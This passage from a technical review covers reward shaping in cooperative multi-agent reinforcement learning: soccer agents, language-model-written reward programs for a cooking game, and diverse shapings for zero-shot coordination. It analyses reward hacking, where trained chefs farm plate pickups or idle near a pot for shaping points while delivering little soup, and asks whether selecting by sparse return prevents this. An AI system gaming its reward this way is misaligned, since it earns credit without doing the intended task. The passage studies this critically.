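Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, tracked how the weights on dense rewards changed in a simulated game of two-a-side soccer. Each player received one of these rewards for moving towards the ball. Early in training, both teammates chased the ball and crowded around it. The weight on this reward then fell quickly as the population of agents evolved, and the players began to spread out. The total number of passes stayed about the same, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common.

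Liu and colleagues also tested whether a player with the ball would pass to a free teammate when two opponents stood in front of it. After 5 billion training steps, 100 episodes produced no successful passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. After 80 billion steps, the numbers were 76 and 56. None of the dense rewards was for passing, so the players must have learned it because it helped them win. But no comparison group kept its ball-chasing weight fixed, and with that much practice the players might have learned to pass even if the weight had never changed.

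This approach also helps with old habits, because an unsuccessful agent copies a better agent's network and weights instead of unlearning its behaviour step by step. This only works if some agent in the population has avoided the habit.

### A search over reward programs

Urgun and Gungor apply selection by results to whole reward functions, which a language model writes as short computer programs. One round of their search has five steps:

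1. The language model receives a description of the task, a list of the quantities that the simulator reports, and summaries of earlier programs and their results.
2. It writes four reward programs, each of which takes the events of a time step and returns a shaping reward for each chef.
3. The software checks that each program runs, copes with missing data and always gives the same output for the same input. It also clips the rewards to a fixed range. If a program crashes, the language model sees the error message and has a limited number of attempts to repair it.
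4. A new team trains on each valid program for 21 iterations, and λ stays fixed throughout.
5. The software ranks the programs by the sparse return alone, at 20 points per soup. The language model also sees the payoff imbalance, incentive alignment and action coupling of each team, but these don't affect the ranking.

The search ran for two rounds in each kitchen, so it tried at most eight programs. The table shows the average sparse return of the selected teams and of a team trained on the sparse reward alone.

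| Kitchen | Sparse reward only | Selected in round 1 | Selected in round 2 | Soups, sparse only | Soups, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 | 7.40 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 | 1.60 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 | 0.15 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 | 11.55 | 19.05 |

Eleven of the twelve returns in the paper are exactly 20 times the number of soups. The exception, mentioned in the first section, is the sparse team in Coordination Ring. The most likely explanation is that its soup count of 0.15 is a misprint for 0.65, which would fit both the return and the paper's description of the improvement as "nearly 12-fold". An increase from 0.15 to 7.65 would be 51-fold.

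The scores are also hard to compare with other studies' scores. In CooT's version of Asymmetric Advantages, also with 200 time steps, the best-matched pairs of agents earned at most 220 points, less than Urgun and Gungor's team earned even without shaping. Cramped Room has only one pot, so making 9.40 soups in 200 steps allows about 21 steps per soup. If a soup cooks for the usual 20 steps, the chefs have hardly any time to empty the pot and add three more onions. Urgun and Gungor's version probably has faster cooking or simpler recipes. The differences within each row are still informative if all the teams played by the same rules.

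### Whether the search prevents reward hacking

Urgun and Gungor write that selecting by the sparse return prevents reward hacking. Part of this claim has a good argument behind it. Chefs who only farm plates deliver no soup, so the program that trained them will rank last. Ranking by the sparse return would also put the five episodes from the section on checks before training in the right order, regardless of their dense reward.

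But selection can only choose among the programs it has. If all eight can be farmed, it picks the one whose team farms least or cooks best in between. It can also pick a flawed program over a sound one. If one team delivers six soups and farms plates in its spare time, while another delivers five and never farms, selection picks the first team's program. That is the right choice by deliveries, but the chefs still have a reason to farm because λ never falls.

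The length of training matters for the same reason. Each team trained for only 21 iterations before the software evaluated it. The StarCraft team trained with MA-Trace won almost every battle early on but lost most of them much later, so a search that stopped early would have chosen the reward that later made the team lose. Anyone who trains a team for longer on the selected program has to keep checking the team's deliveries.

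Clipping large rewards does not close this gap, because it limits how much a chef can earn at once but not how often. A chef can still benefit from repeatedly picking up a plate worth 1 point if it can do so often enough.

The experiments do not test the claim. The baseline team had only the sparse reward, so it had no dense reward to exploit. Urgun and Gungor plot the sparse score of every program they tried, but they don't show one whose team collected a lot of shaping reward and delivered little. The team may have exploited a low-scoring program, or the program may simply have been useless. A direct test would add a reward with a known loophole to the candidates, or repeat the search while selecting programs by total reward and compare the winners.

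Some of the improvement may also be luck. Each program had one training run, and the best of eight runs will usually score higher than a single baseline run even if the programs don't help. If the standard deviation between runs were 20 points, the best of eight would beat the baseline by about 28 points on average. That would account for most of the 40-point gain in Cramped Room, but not for the gains of 71 in Forced Coordination and 140 in Coordination Ring.

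In *LLM-ALSO* (2026), language models propose changes to the shaping reward during training. Whether a change is adopted depends on the measured results of separate training branches. A reference branch starts from the same point and keeps its original reward, so designers can see how much the team would have improved without any changes.

Better evidence that language models write flawed rewards comes from single-agent tasks. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The two main faults were "reward flooding", in which shaping rewards pile up, and misunderstandings of the environment's data. Their software ran a short training session and flagged a reward if the agent averaged a return above 0.5 but succeeded less than 20% of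 the time. The language model then used this diagnosis to revise the reward.

In one larger key-and-door task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time with a revised reward. In a task that required crossing a gap in lava, the first reward the model wrote lowered success from 64% to 38%, and the revised one raised it only to 54%. A search should therefore keep the plain sparse reward among its candidates, in case none of the shaped rewards beats it.

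Wang and colleagues also found that much of the benefit came from giving the model general warnings about common faults. When the model received these warnings before writing its first reward, diagnosis and revision produced no clear further gain in any of six comparisons. A population of rewards from four calls to the model was also competitive, given the same number of training episodes. So trying several rewards and measuring the results may matter more than the feedback between rounds, whose effect Urgun and Gungor did not test separately.

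### Training on many shaping rewards at once

Agents trained together on the best reward a search can find work well as a team, but they may be paired with partners trained on different rewards. In a cooking task, for example, one chef may have earned points for plates and another for standing near the pot, although both share the goal of delivering soups. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) therefore uses ten shaping rewards instead of looking for a single best one.

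Each of their rewards has six weights between 0 and 10. Three are for placing ingredients in a pot, picking up a plate and picking up soup. The others are for being close to the plates, a pot or a soup. Powell and colleagues chose sets of ten rewards in four ways:

- **Random.** They drew every weight at random.
- **Stratified grid.** They divided the range of each weight into ten bands and used each band once.
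- **Language model.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten varied rewards after seeing the results of 41 earlier ones.
- **Prediction.** A small neural network learned from the same 41 results to predict the sparse return, and picked the most promising of 1,000 random rewards.

For each reward, they trained a group of agents with different styles of play, plus one agent that learned to cooperate with all of them. The ten cooperative agents then controlled one chef together by voting on every action. Their test partners had trained separately on random rewards that the ten had not seen. The table shows the average sparse return in three kitchens.

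| Agent | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard shaping | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten agents voting, standard shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voting, random | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voting, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten voting, prediction | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten voting, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

The paper's headline improvement of 62.2% to 119.2% is for the prediction and stratified-grid methods, compared with ten voting agents that all had the standard shaping. The random and language-model methods improved on the same baseline by 27% to 102.5%. Voting also helped a great deal without varied rewards, more than tripling the return in Random3.

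The test somewhat favours varied training, because the partners' rewards used the same six weights and the same range as in training. A partner rewarded for something else, such as passing onions, might be harder to work with. The stratified grid was one of the two best methods, and it takes less work than the other because it needs no earlier results.

Powell and colleagues did not measure reward farming, although a chef could collect a reward for being near a pot by standing still beside it. Three of the ten random rewards in Random3 led to very poor results during training, and the agents that learned from them still voted. The other agents can outvote a few bad ones if they agree, but voting would not help if most of the rewards led agents to learn the same bad habit.
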